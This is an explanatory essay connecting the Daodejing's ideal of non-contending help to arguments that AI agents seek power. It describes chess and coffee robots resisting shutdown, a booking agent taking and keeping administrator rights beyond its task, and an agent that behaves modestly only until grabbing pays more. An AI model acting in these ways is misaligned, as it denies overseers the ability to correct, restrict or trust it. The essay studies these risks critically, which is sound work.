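# Non-contending helpfulness and whether AI agents can be built to avoid accumulating power

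## Helpful agents, power and the Daodejing

Non-contending helpfulness is the ideal of doing people good without gaining position, possessions or a hold over them in the process. The phrase combines an idea from the *Daodejing*, a short Chinese classic of the fourth and third centuries BCE, with a problem in the design of artificial intelligence (AI). In the *Daodejing*, water is a model because it benefits all creatures without contending with them, that is, without competing for place or credit. Researchers on AI safety have argued that a machine with almost any goal will have a reason to gain power. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether an agent can do people a great deal of good and end up with no more power than it began with. Helping requires means such as money, access or trust, and a helper who has gathered them for one job may still have them when the job is over.

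### Agents, rewards and policies

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is not much of an agent by itself. It becomes part of one when developers build it into a larger system in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

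Much of the formal work uses a barer picture, the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on learning from rewards, build it up as follows. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then pass into a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The chances of each new state and reward depend only on the present state and the action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. The reward function is the rule that fixes the rewards, and through it the designer specifies the goal. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action the agent will take (or the probability of each action). Finally there is the discount rate, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The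 agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, the distant future counts for nearly as much as the present.

Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the robot can search when its battery is charged, which brings in three cans and leaves the battery low. When the battery is low, it can wait for people to bring it cans, at one can per step, or recharge, which brings in none. Each can earns a reward of 1. Starting from a low battery, always waiting earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). Alternating between recharging and searching earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, for a discounted total of 3γ/(1 − γ²). The second total is larger when γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9 the two policies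 earn 10 and about 14.2, and at γ = 0.3 they earn about 1.4 and 1.0.

The reward function in this example counts only cans. Yet a sufficiently farsighted robot gets energy first, because energy lets it collect cans later. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how. This is sensible, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game, but it leaves the choice of means to the agent. They also treat anything the agent cannot change at will as outside it, so the battery is part of the robot's surroundings. A bank balance or a password would also be outside the agent, and an agent can act to change those too.

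### Power, resources and influence

In its plainest sense, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from this sense in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. On their account, money is power because it serves many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are harder to pursue. A hermit who can build, hunt and mend has a good deal of this kind of power without having power over anyone else.

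Power over people is a relation between parties. FutureLearn's *Different modes of power* gives two classic definitions. For the sociologist Max Weber, power is the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. For AI agents, power over people is mostly a matter of determining what people can do or get. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power Pt 2* (2013) cites Sik Hung Ng's observation that theorists of consensus stress power to do things, while theorists of conflict stress power over others. Arguments about AI involve a similar distinction. People pay for a more capable assistant because it has more power to do things, but they mostly fear its power over people. The power to do things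 can easily become power over people. For example, someone who holds the only key to a building can open the door and also decide who else gets in.

The form of power also matters. Resources are general-purpose means such as money, computing capacity, credentials and data. An auditor can list them, and their holder can usually hand them back. Influence works through what other people believe, choose or have come to depend on, and it does not appear in an inventory. The Encyclopedia of Political Theory (2010) describes how political theorists came to look for power in agenda-setting, which keeps certain questions from coming up, and then in whatever distorts people's view of their own interests, the "third face" of power that Steven Lukes defended as a radical view. Weber's definition fits these cases badly, since people who never see the alternative have nothing to resist. An assistant with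 no money or passwords could have this kind of influence simply by drawing up the shortlist from which everyone else chooses.

A helper needs some resources, and any helper people listen to has some influence. The problem is accumulation, which means gaining more resources or influence than a task requires, or keeping them after the task ends.

### Why almost any goal favours survival and resources

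The standard argument that AI agents will gather power is that space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost every goal, so an agent can seek them without greed or malice. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example, set out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also needs computing power to work out its moves, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Because its goal concerns only chess, that goal gives no weight to the people who already have the resources it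 could use.

Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would help. He considered a system that could better achieve its goal by rewriting its own code. If its designers put up a barrier, the system will try to get around it. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build a second agent to do the work.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the simplest example. Even an agent that places no value on its own existence can, in many scenarios, do more for a goal that extends into the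 future if it continues to exist. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this because it suggests an urge, whereas most people have good reason to file their tax returns without ordinarily feeling an urge to do so.

An agent with a small goal may still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that aims only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before. But if the agent gives up nothing it values by checking, and has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring the means to check. The argument depends heavily on the agent giving up nothing it values. Bostrom allows that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may find the effort not worth making, and that one with access to reliable expert advice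 may have little need for knowledge of its own.

The same is true when the goal is to help someone. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. It concludes, as with chess, that the robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Because the robot has no other goal, it has no reason to reject any way of getting the coffee, so the helpfulness of the errand does not protect its owner.

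Philosophers disagree about how much the argument shows. Tarsney, who treats survival, resources and information as forms of power, finds an element of truth in it but thinks it may be of little use for prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and finds a bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. On Tarsney's reading, Gallow does not count the pursuit of power among the convergent goals. The bearing of formal theorems, including those of Turner and colleagues, on real systems is also disputed. The informal argument does show that agents with many different goals have a reason to stay in operation and gather resources, but other reasons can outweigh it, and the argument does not show how often they will.

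### The Daodejing

Some of the *Daodejing* reads as advice to people who already had power and were gathering more. In the introduction to his translation, Ivanhoe understands the book, also called the *Laozi*, partly as a reaction to the Warring States period, the long rivalry between Chinese states that ended in 221 BCE. Its compilers condemned wars of expansion and corrupt government, and they traced both to the greed and ambition of rulers. Chapter 53 contrasts a resplendent court with overgrown fields and empty granaries, and calls the display "taking pride in robbery". In chapter 75 the people go hungry because those above them take too much in taxes. Chapter 31 likens a military victory to a funeral. But the compilers were not strict pacifists, since in chapter 30 those who are good at military action "achieve their goal and then stop".

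Chapter 46 of the Daodejing calls "the desire to acquire" the worst calamity. Ivanhoe links such passages to a belief that people's natural desires are modest, and that excessive ones lead to want and self-destruction. Omohundro gives a different explanation for acquisition. His chess robot has a single, modest goal but acquires things because they are useful for reaching it. A ruler with few wants might likewise keep a large army for safety. So even a complete cure for greed would not obviously stop an agent from gathering power as a means to something else.

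Most scholars now think the Daodejing is a composite text, though tradition attributes it to a single author, Laozi or the "Old Master", an older contemporary of Confucius. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Laozi*, people probably began writing down sayings under Laozi's name in the later fifth century BCE; several overlapping collections formed and merged during the fourth, and the text was fairly stable by the middle of the third. Ivanhoe also regards it as a composite, but thinks a single editor may have compiled it in a short time.

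The oldest surviving copies of the Daodejing are bamboo slips that archaeologists excavated in 1993 from a tomb at Guodian, in Hubei province, dating from about 300 BCE. They hold some 2,000 characters of a text that now has about 5,000. Two silk manuscripts from a tomb of 168 BCE at Mawangdui contain all of the present chapters, with the two halves of the book in reverse order. The Guodian slips already include, in whole or in part, chapters 30, 31 and 46 on war and acquisition, and chapter 17 on the ruler whom people hardly notice. They do not include chapter 8, the passage on water, but robbers had entered the tomb before the excavation, so this is only weak evidence that the chapter did not yet exist.

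The Daodejing is short, and readers have interpreted it in very different ways. The sense of many of its images is unclear, and some chapters seem to contradict others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes modern interpreters who take it for a record of ancient myth, a work of mysticism or metaphysics, a guide to a simple life, or a political handbook for the ruling class. In 809, a Tang dynasty commentator presented it to his emperor as a treatise on military strategy. In chapter 7, sages "put themselves last and yet come first", which could describe modest people who come first without seeking power, or explain how to gain power through modesty. The manuscripts and the historical setting rule out some readings of the book, but they don't settle which of these two is right.

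### A booking agent in a clinic

A hypothetical case connects the two bodies of thought. A small clinic with two doctors and a receptionist uses an AI agent to handle bookings. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every appointment it fills, and it has three options.

The agent can work with the access it was given, which lets it read the calendar, offer and move appointments, and send messages to patients. Occasionally it runs into a setting that only an administrator can change, such as a holiday block that a doctor forgot to lift, and asks the receptionist. The receptionist may take an hour to reply, and a slot may go unfilled.

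The agent can instead obtain administrator rights over the whole system and keep them. It can then lift the block itself immediately, and it can also open billing records, close staff accounts and change anyone's permissions, including its own.

Or it can do nothing. It gains no power that way, and the patients wait on the telephone.

Administrator rights are as useful to this agent as the battery is to the robot. Getting them takes time and fills no appointment that morning, but over several months the benefit outweighs the time spent, so the more weight the agent gives to the future, the more reason it has to get them. They would be just as useful if the reward counted paid invoices instead of appointments, and the reward doesn't penalize keeping them. They are a resource that also gives the agent power over people, since it could now decide which staff can log in.

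Working with the original access avoids all that, but the agent may still gain power. Suppose it makes every booking for a year, and makes them well. By then the receptionist may have forgotten how to run the diary without it, and the clinic may find it hard to switch the agent off or refuse it anything, even though its permissions haven't changed.

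## Benefiting others without contending

An agent that books a clinic's appointments well may become hard to refuse, even if it uses only its original access. Whether it has contended with anybody depends on what counts as contending. The *Daodejing* does not define *buzheng*, "not contending", but a reader can work out a definition from a handful of passages.

The best-known passage is chapter 8, which compares the highest good to water. In Ivanhoe's translation, water is good at "benefiting the myriad creatures, while not contending with them". "Them" refers to the creatures that water benefits, so the point is about more than how to treat rivals. Water also settles in places that people find repellent, on low ground that nobody else is trying to occupy.

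Other chapters apply the same standard to the Way (*dao*), the book's name for the source of all things and the course they take when undisturbed, and to sages, who follow it. Chapters 10 and 51 end with the same four lines, in which the highest kind of virtue is to "produce without possessing", to act without expecting a reward, and to "lead without lording over". The lines describe how the Way treats the things it produces in chapter 51, but they follow a series of questions to a person in chapter 10, so that person is held to the same standard as the Way. The sages of chapter 2 turn nobody away, and "when their work is done, they do not linger". Chapter 9 describes a vessel that tips over when filled to the brim and advises withdrawing once the work is done, and chapter 81 states plainly that "sages do not accumulate".

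Taken together, these passages give non-contention four parts: somebody receives a benefit, and the helper competes for no position, keeps nothing afterwards and claims no credit. An act can have some of these parts without the others. Suppose a woman mends her neighbour's roof after a storm. If she holds on to a key to the house, she has kept something. If she returns the key but mentions the roof at every village meeting, she is claiming credit. If she did the job for nothing in order to drive the local roofer out of business, she was competing for a position. If she had stayed at home, she would have contended with nobody, but her neighbour would have received no benefit.

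The booking agent passes all four tests, at least on a literal reading. But chapters 2 and 9 assume work that ends, and a clinic's bookings never do, so the agent has no obvious point at which to withdraw. Chapter 79 raises a different doubt, because its sages hold the creditor's half of a contract but do not demand payment. That is generous, but they could still demand it later, and a debtor might prefer that they cancel the claim.

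### Passivity, obedience, self-sacrifice and benevolence

Several more familiar ideals superficially resemble non-contention. Passivity is the easiest to distinguish from it. Chapter 8 goes on to praise ability in business and timeliness in action, and in chapter 64 sages deal with disorder before it begins, which takes more attention than waiting for it.

Obedience comes closer to benefiting others without contending. The sages in chapter 49 have no fixed hearts of their own and adopt the people's, but they also regard the people as children, which is not how a servant usually regards an employer. An obedient servant will also contend whenever the master orders it. The person in chapter 30 who "serves a ruler with the Way" will not conquer the world for him by force, so this kind of service has a limit that the ruler doesn't set.

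The ideal also does not require self-sacrifice. In chapter 13, the world is to be entrusted to people who care for their own bodies, and chapter 44 raises the question of whether fame or property is worth as much as one's body. Chapter 78 supports self-sacrifice more, since its true king takes on the disgrace and misfortune of the state. Ivanhoe connects this with an old motif in which rulers offer themselves to Heaven in place of their people. So a non-contending helper may well make sacrifices, but the sacrifices are not what makes the help good.

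The contrast with benevolence is less clear-cut. Confucius and his followers taught that people become good through study, ritual and the imitation of good examples, and benevolence was among their chief virtues. In chapter 5 of the *Daodejing*, Heaven and earth "are not benevolent" and treat all creatures as straw dogs, ceremonial offerings that people cherished during a rite and then threw away. In chapter 18, benevolence appears only after people have abandoned the Way. Yet chapter 8 counts benevolence as the good in dealings with others, and chapter 67 puts loving kindness first among three treasures, so the compilers can't have objected to kindness itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they objected to a programme of moral improvement that treated the symptoms of decline and made goodness a mark of distinction when it should have been commonplace.

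In an essay on virtue, Ivanhoe observes that Confucians and Daoists both credited good people with a power to attract others. Confucius compared the good ruler to the Pole Star, to which the other stars pay homage, and to a wind that bends the grass. People look up to such a ruler and try to become like him. The Daoist sage attracts people as a valley does, by lying below them and taking them in, and they relax and stop striving. Because the Confucian ruler holds a high position, others may compete to be near him. Chapter 3 of the Daodejing recommends not honouring the worthy, to prevent such competition.

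### The chapters on fighting

Chapters 67 to 69 give advice on how to fight, even though war seems the clearest case of contention. According to these chapters, a person with loving kindness will be secure in defence and victorious in attack. Good strategists would rather play guest than host, which Ivanhoe explains as letting the other side move first, and would rather retreat a foot than advance an inch. When the armies meet, the side that grieves wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets these chapters as not ruling out fighting, but holds that a person who follows the Way would not wage a war of aggression.

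So non-contention must allow for opposing others, as a defender opposes an invader without wanting anything the invader has. Chapter 30 describes soldiers who achieve their goal and then stop. This suggests that a reasonable test is whether the fighter sought the fight, made it bigger than necessary, or kept anything afterward.

Chapter 68 fits this test badly. Its model is a commander who conquers enemies without confronting them, and he has both "the Virtue of noncontention" and "the power of using others". Nobody in the chapter receives a benefit. If that is non-contention, it is a technique that an ambitious conqueror could master.

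### Conduct or motive

The passages require both a certain conduct (not possessing, lingering or dominating people) and a certain state of mind (not expecting a reward). A person can have either without the other, and an onlooker can check the conduct much more easily than the state of mind.

The state of mind belongs to a second idea, *wuwei* or nonaction. The word literally means "without doing", but Slingerland argues in *Effortless Action* (2000) that it concerns a person's state of mind while acting and has little to do with how much they do. One of his examples is Cook Ding, from the *Zhuangzi*, another early Daoist book, who has cut up oxen for nineteen years without dulling his blade because he guides it through the openings that are already there. He does a great deal, with full concentration and no inner struggle. On Slingerland's account, people in this state still make choices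 and may stop to weigh them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nonaction as the opposite of action driven by self-serving desire. Doing less is therefore a result of nonaction, not a way to reach it. The entry's example is alcohol. A person who doesn't crave it will naturally drink little. Someone who sets out to drink less also drinks little, but this is not nonaction because it involves purposeful striving. Similarly, a helper who refuses a key in order to look trustworthy takes less but still acts from a self-serving desire.

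How strict this standard is depends partly on translation. Chapter 38 ranks kinds of goodness, and in Ivanhoe's version people of the highest virtue practise nonaction and "never act for ulterior motives". Slingerland translates the same phrase as holding "nothing in regard", and explains that decline begins once people value something and pursue it. A helper who sincerely aims at other people's good meets the standard in Ivanhoe's wording, but may already fail it in Slingerland's if helpfulness has become a conscious goal. In both versions, though, people of the highest benevolence also meet this condition and still rank below those of the highest virtue, because they act. Nonaction therefore requires more than freedom from ulterior motives, even if that is the easiest part to explain.

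Water has no motives. If it is a fair model, non-contention requires having no grasping motive but doesn't require having a kind one. In this respect it is a lower standard than Confucian benevolence, which may be why the image has seemed so easy to apply to things that are not people.

A third idea, *ziran* or naturalness, concerns those being helped. It means being "so of itself", developing as one does when nobody forces it. In chapter 64 sages support all creatures in their natural condition, so the helper's restraint lets the people helped go their own way. O'Neill (2026) argues in *Natural but not ziran* that naturalness in this sense belongs mainly to the people, and that the sage's contribution is opposite and complementary, knowing what is enough and when to stop. In chapter 44 these are the way to avoid disgrace and danger. They take effort, and the sages in chapter 64 even "desire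 to be without desires". O'Neill does not think this makes them artificial, because stopping is as much a part of nature as growing. In chapter 23, for example, storms blow themselves out within a day.

This is in some tension with the view that deliberate abstention misses the point. O'Neill's version is easier to apply because one can often find out whether a helper stopped at "enough" without knowing what it was thinking. The idea of "enough" also separates using resources for a task from accumulating them.

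### When yielding wins

In chapter 8 of the Daodejing, water nourishes things. In chapter 78, it attacks what is stiff and strong, and nothing does this better. In chapter 66, the rivers and the ocean rule over a hundred valleys because they lie lower and everything runs down into them.

People in these chapters also benefit from lowliness. Sages put themselves last and come first (chapter 7). They do not brag, so others accord them merit (chapter 22). Because they do not contend, "no one in the world can contend with them" (chapters 22 and 66). Chapter 81 rules out accumulation but adds that the more sages give to others, the more they possess. Chapter 59 even recommends "deeply accumulating Virtue", by which one can come to possess the state. If Virtue is a power that wins people's support, as Ivanhoe thinks, then sages gain influence in return, and they could have any amount of it without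 storing any goods.

All this can be read as strategy. Chapter 36 strongly supports this reading: "What you intend to steal from, you first must provide for." In chapter 61 a great state can take a smaller one by placing itself below it, and in chapter 66 anyone who wants to be above the people must proclaim himself below them. The Tang commentator who presented the book to his emperor as a military treatise had ample textual support.

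An agent that learns this lesson will yield only as long as yielding brings more reward than grabbing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a helper receives a reward of 1 at every step while people trust it, and that it can at any time grab something worth 5, after which nobody will deal with it again. With a discount factor of γ, yielding forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 5 whenever γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 10, so the agent yields. If the value of grabbing then unexpectedly rises to 20, the agent grabs, having behaved until then exactly as a sincere helper would.

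On another reading, success comes only as a by-product, to people who are not seeking it, as sleep comes to people who have stopped trying to fall asleep. Chapter 7 suggests that sages can perfect themselves because "they have no thought of themselves". In chapter 48, a person gains the world by following no activity and falls short of it "as soon as one actively tries". Ivanhoe finds a common theme in the book that self-conscious effort to excel defeats itself.

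If this is right, an agent that yields in order to benefit should stop benefiting. The obvious cause would be other people, who see through calculated modesty and withdraw their support. Early Chinese thinkers were confident that people could do this. As Slingerland describes it, they believed that true effortlessness showed in a person's bearing and that others responded to virtue by instinct. Without that assumption, the by-product reading gives little protection against calculated yielding. Where people can't tell a calculating helper from a sincere one, both get the same rewards, so yielding still works as a strategy.

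Perhaps the lines give no advice and only describe what tends to happen, such as water collecting on low ground or the overbearing coming to bad ends, as in chapter 42. Ivanhoe likens the pull of the sage's virtue to the natural tendency of things to move down towards low, safe ground. That no one can contend with a person who doesn't contend is close to a truism, since a contest needs two parties. An agent could know all this and never act on it, much as a doctor knows that her income depends on illness but doesn't wish anyone ill. Uncomfortably, on this reading, power comes to good helpers whether they want it or not. They would have to hand it back, which is where chapter 9's advice about withdrawing applies.

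No single reading fits every passage. It is hard to deny the cunning in chapter 36 or to find any at the end of chapter 7, and a composite book may contain both views. For someone deciding how far to trust a yielding agent, the worry is that its yielding is strategic, because a strategic agent behaves well only while that serves its goals.

### Trying not to try

A person who reads these chapters and wants to become non-contending has a problem, because wanting it is already a kind of striving. Slingerland calls the general form of this problem the paradox of *wuwei*. Early Confucians and Daoists both held up effortless action as a state that people had to achieve, which meant trying not to try. A shorter statement, *The Paradox of Wu-Wei*, traces the tension to teachers who all wanted their audience to be effortless and thought that it was not effortless yet.

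Slingerland sorts the replies by where they locate the source of goodness. One camp, in which he places the *Daodejing*, the *Zhuangzi* and the Confucian Mencius, holds that people are already good deep down and only need to let it show. This view makes it hard to explain why people behave so badly. Members of this camp also tend to reintroduce effort, as when chapter 52 of the *Daodejing* tells the reader to stop up the openings and close the gates, which later Daoists took as instructions for physical exercises.

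The other camp, led by the Confucian Xunzi, holds that people have no such resources and need long training, like dancers who drill until every awkward movement has gone. But training may produce the right behavior without the right motive. A pianist can play a sonata well while thinking about lunch, but someone who gives to the poor for a tax break has not been generous, however much the poor receive. Aristotle distinguished crafts from virtues in the same way, and concluded that moral training can only develop beginnings that a good upbringing has already supplied.

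Commentators on the *Daodejing* disagreed about something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commentary attributed to Heshang Gong holds that sages are rare people born with a special endowment, while Wang Bi's holds that everyone shares the same nature and sages are those who fully realize it. On the Heshang Gong view, the paradox hardly applies to sages, because they never had to try, and everyone else can at best imitate them.

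Slingerland believes that the paradox is genuine and that no reply fully resolves it. He points out that it came back centuries later, when Chinese and Japanese Buddhists disputed whether enlightenment is sudden or gradual. This is some evidence for his view, though people can also argue for centuries over a badly framed question. Ivanhoe has proposed treating the paradox as a riddle. Knightly replies in *The Paradox of Wuwei?* (2013) that this framing is unhelpful, and defends the paradox at least for the *Zhuangzi* and the *Daodejing*.

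Separating conduct from motive solves part of the problem. Trying to return a key, or to leave when the work is done, is not self-defeating. It is also not contradictory to make an effort now so as to need none later, as people do when they learn to ride a bicycle. But the reason for making the effort is still a problem. A person who takes up modesty for its rewards may become so good at it that it takes no effort, and still be doing it for the rewards. Confucius and Mencius both worried about the "village worthy", who observed every outward form of virtue but lacked the disposition. Confucius called him the thief of virtue. His neighbours, who could judge him only by his conduct, could easily have taken him for a good man.

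## The ruler who does not interfere

In chapter 17 of the *Daodejing*, the best ruler is one whose people barely know that he exists. They love and praise the second best, fear the next and despise the worst. The best ruler completes his work without drawing attention to it, and the people conclude that it happened by itself. This is non-contention in government, since the ruler benefits the people and leaves them the credit.

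Chapter 57 gives the reasoning. The more prohibitions there are, the poorer people become, and the more prominent the laws, the more thieves there will be. So a sage does nothing and wants nothing, and the people transform themselves, prosper and become simple. The chapter offers no evidence for this bold theory of crime, but it does explain how leaving people alone could help them, if they already tend to do well and the ruler's schemes get in their way.

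Chapter 37 offers the same prospect to any lord or king who can keep to the Way, but its second half fits poorly with non-interference. If desires stir again after everything has transformed itself, the speaker will press them down with nameless uncarved wood, the book's image for simplicity, and that means acting on other people.

Chapter 3 goes further, describing sages who empty people's hearts and fill their bellies, keep them without knowledge or desires, and make sure the clever do not dare to act. Chapter 65 praises the ancients for using the Way to keep people ignorant, or perhaps "simple" (the Chinese word allows both), because people who know too much are hard to govern.

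On the most charitable reading, the knowledge is cunning and the desires are for rare goods and honours, which a ruler can discourage by not flaunting such things. The sage also gives up what he takes from others, and in chapter 20 he describes his own mind as a fool's. But he chose to become simple, whereas his people never had the chance to turn down an alternative because they hadn't heard of one. If they report that they did everything by themselves, their word isn't very good evidence.

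### Whether this ruler has power

Scholars have debated the ruler's power mainly by asking whether the *Daodejing* is an anarchist book, that is, whether it rejects coercive authority. Clark (1998), in *The Tao of Anarchy*, calls it "one of the great anarchist classics". He reads the sage as primarily a person who understands the Way, who need not hold office and whose power "comes from the force of example alone". His best evidence is chapter 57, in which the people transform themselves without being made to. Chapter 75 complains about taxes and blames the people's unruliness on a ruler who does too much. Clark concludes that good rule can only mean no rule, though one might conclude only that a good ruler taxes less. He answers the objection that no society could live like this by citing anthropological evidence that chiefs among many peoples of the Americas had no power to command anyone.

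If Clark is right, the ruler has influence, but only the kind that a good example has, and people can ignore a good example.

Stamatov (2014), in *The Laozi and Anarchism*, objects that the *Laozi* condemns a way of governing rather than government itself. A ruler who does too many things could do fewer and still rule. Anarchist readers cite chapter 49, in which the sage takes the people's ideas as his own, so order seems to come from below. Stamatov sets it beside chapter 60, which likens ruling a big country to cooking a small fish. Too much handling spoils the fish, but it still needs a cook. He concludes that ruler and people act on each other. Some anarchist readers had treated nonaction, not-knowing and not-desiring as shared attitudes that dissolve the difference between ruler and ruled. Stamatov's most telling passage against this is chapter 3, where he points out that nonaction is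 for the ruler, while ignorance and the absence of desire are for the people, as a result of the ruler's conduct.

Alex Feldt made a stronger claim in a 2010 paper that Stamatov draws on. He argued that a ruler must have somebody to rule, and can rule that person only if he is able to force her to act when necessary. The ruler might never use force, but the means must exist. Feldt found them in the ministers, who govern from day to day while the ruler stays passive, watches, and changes policy when things depart from the Way. Feldt also thought that the compilers were sceptical of Confucian norms, not of political authority. In chapter 17, after all, the ruler whom people love and praise is only second best but still a ruler.

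Much of this depends on Feldt's definition of a ruler. Flavel and Hall (2020), in *State Maternalism*, reply that a ruler without the means of coercion is the paradox that the *Daodejing* celebrates, so a definition can't refute it. They add that no passage shows ministers coercing anyone for the ruler, and that the unused weapons in chapter 80 concern neighbouring states. But they also reject the anarchist reading, because the ruler stands above the people in chapter 66 and treats them as children in chapter 49.

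They call his position "maternalism". A maternal ruler feeds the people and arranges the conditions in which they flourish but gives no commands, whereas a paternalist interferes with people against their will for their own good. Chapter 10's ideal of producing without possessing is the best support for this.

Flavel and Hall acknowledge that their sage still controls people. He hides what he does and acts for the people's good whether or not they agree. He avoids laws and punishments because they work badly, not because people have a right to be left alone. He controls people through influence, which could be as thorough as control by police.

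Force does appear in the book. The speaker in chapter 74 considers seizing and killing wrongdoers, then warns against killing in place of the official executioner. The chapter compares this to cutting wood in place of a master carpenter, which usually ends in injured hands. Many commentators take the executioner to be Heaven. If he is a human official, the passage fits Feldt's ruler, who leaves force to others, much better than it fits a maternal ruler.

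The age of the chapters also matters. The surviving Guodian slips include chapters 17, 37 and 57 but neither 3 nor 65, so a reader who had only the slips could more easily call their advice anarchist. The complete text better supports the critics of the anarchist reading, because a sage without an office fits badly into a book that discusses taxes, armies and how a great state can take over a small one.

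### Shen Buhai and Han Fei

Other early Chinese writers recommended inactivity to rulers who had no intention of giving up power. Shen Buhai was chief minister of the state of Han until his death in 337 BCE, and only fragments of his book survive. In one, he warns that if a ruler lets people see what he wants, they will bait him with it, and that only nonaction lets him find them out. Ministers know more about their departments than the ruler does, and they tell him what he would like to hear, which is harder to do if he hides his preferences.

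Han Fei, who came from that state's ruling family and died in 233 BCE, made this into a system. The book under his name includes two chapters of commentary on the *Laozi*. The ruler he describes keeps still and lets his ministers make proposals. He gives each minister the task that minister proposed, compares the result with the proposal, and rewards or punishes him accordingly. A minister who delivers more than he promised commits as much of an offence as one who delivers less.

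Han Fei illustrates this with Marquis Zhao, whom Shen Buhai had served. The marquis fell asleep drunk, and the keeper of the hat laid a robe over him against the cold. When the marquis woke, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his. Han Fei thought servants who overstepped their duties were more dangerous than the cold, even when they meant well. By that standard, the clinic's booking agent should leave in place a holiday block that a doctor forgot to remove, no matter how many patients are waiting.

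Han Fei's ruler is quiet and hard to read, like the ruler in chapter 17. But in chapter 17 the people credit themselves, whereas Han Fei's ruler takes the credit for whatever goes well and leaves his ministers the blame for the rest. His nonaction also depends on reward and punishment, the "two handles" that he keeps for himself and uses to steer everyone else through their hopes and fears.

In *What Is Taoism?* (1970), the historian Herrlee Creel distinguished "contemplative" from "purposive" Daoism. A contemplative Daoist wants to be at one with the course of things and has no use for power, while a purposive Daoist cultivates the same calm because it gives control over others. Creel found both in the *Daodejing*. The two conflict, since a person who has really stopped wanting things has no reason to seek power. But subjects watching a quiet ruler could not tell which kind he was, so they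 might do better to ask what he could do to them if he chose.

### A master who never interferes

The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom centers on what a ruler could do. On the more familiar "negative" view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the standard republican counterexample, a slave whose kind master never interferes but could do so at any moment. Republicans hold that the slave is still unfree. Pettit makes the same point with a bridled horse whose rider lets it go where it pleases.

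Pettit calls this condition domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A law can therefore restrict people without dominating them, provided they can contest it effectively.

By this test Feldt's ruler dominates his people even if his ministers never interfere. Clark's ruler does not, because a good example forces nobody. The maternal ruler is harder to classify. He gives no orders, but Pettit counts covert manipulation as interference, including control of the agenda and the deceptive shaping of desires, and chapter 3 comes close to that. Arguably he follows the people's interests, since he adopts their hearts as his own (chapter 49). But nothing makes him do so, and people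 he has kept from knowledge would struggle to notice if he stopped. He would dominate them less if he depended on support that they could withdraw. Chapter 66, in which the world gladly supports the sage, may hint at this.

Being barely noticed makes matters worse, because people can't contest a decision if they don't know that anybody made it. Pettit's rough test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow (2023) observes in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this test shows whether people feel dominated, but that it doesn't show whether they are dominated unless they tend to understand their own relationships. The subjects of the best ruler would pass the test because they hardly know that they have a ruler.

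The same problem arises with an agent's permissions. If the booking agent obtained administrator rights and never used them, a log of its actions would show nothing wrong, but it could still lock the staff out later. A list of its permissions would reveal this.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

Sparrow applies Pettit's account to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Many people who worry about such a system hope to make it "friendly", so that it keeps looking after human interests. Sparrow supposes that they succeed. The system could still defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people would live as they liked only because it let them, like pets with a kind owner.

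Sparrow considers several ways a superintelligence might leave people free. A friendly system might interfere only for people's good, but so might a benevolent dictator, whose subjects would still not be free. It might instead ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if it loses that power when it fails to convince its citizens. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might also try to guarantee that the system will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks this is not enough, because the system could still harm people if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to act against people, and he doubts that designers could impose such a limit. Making its motives permanent would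 also make any mistake in them permanent. He concludes that a concern for freedom gives strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

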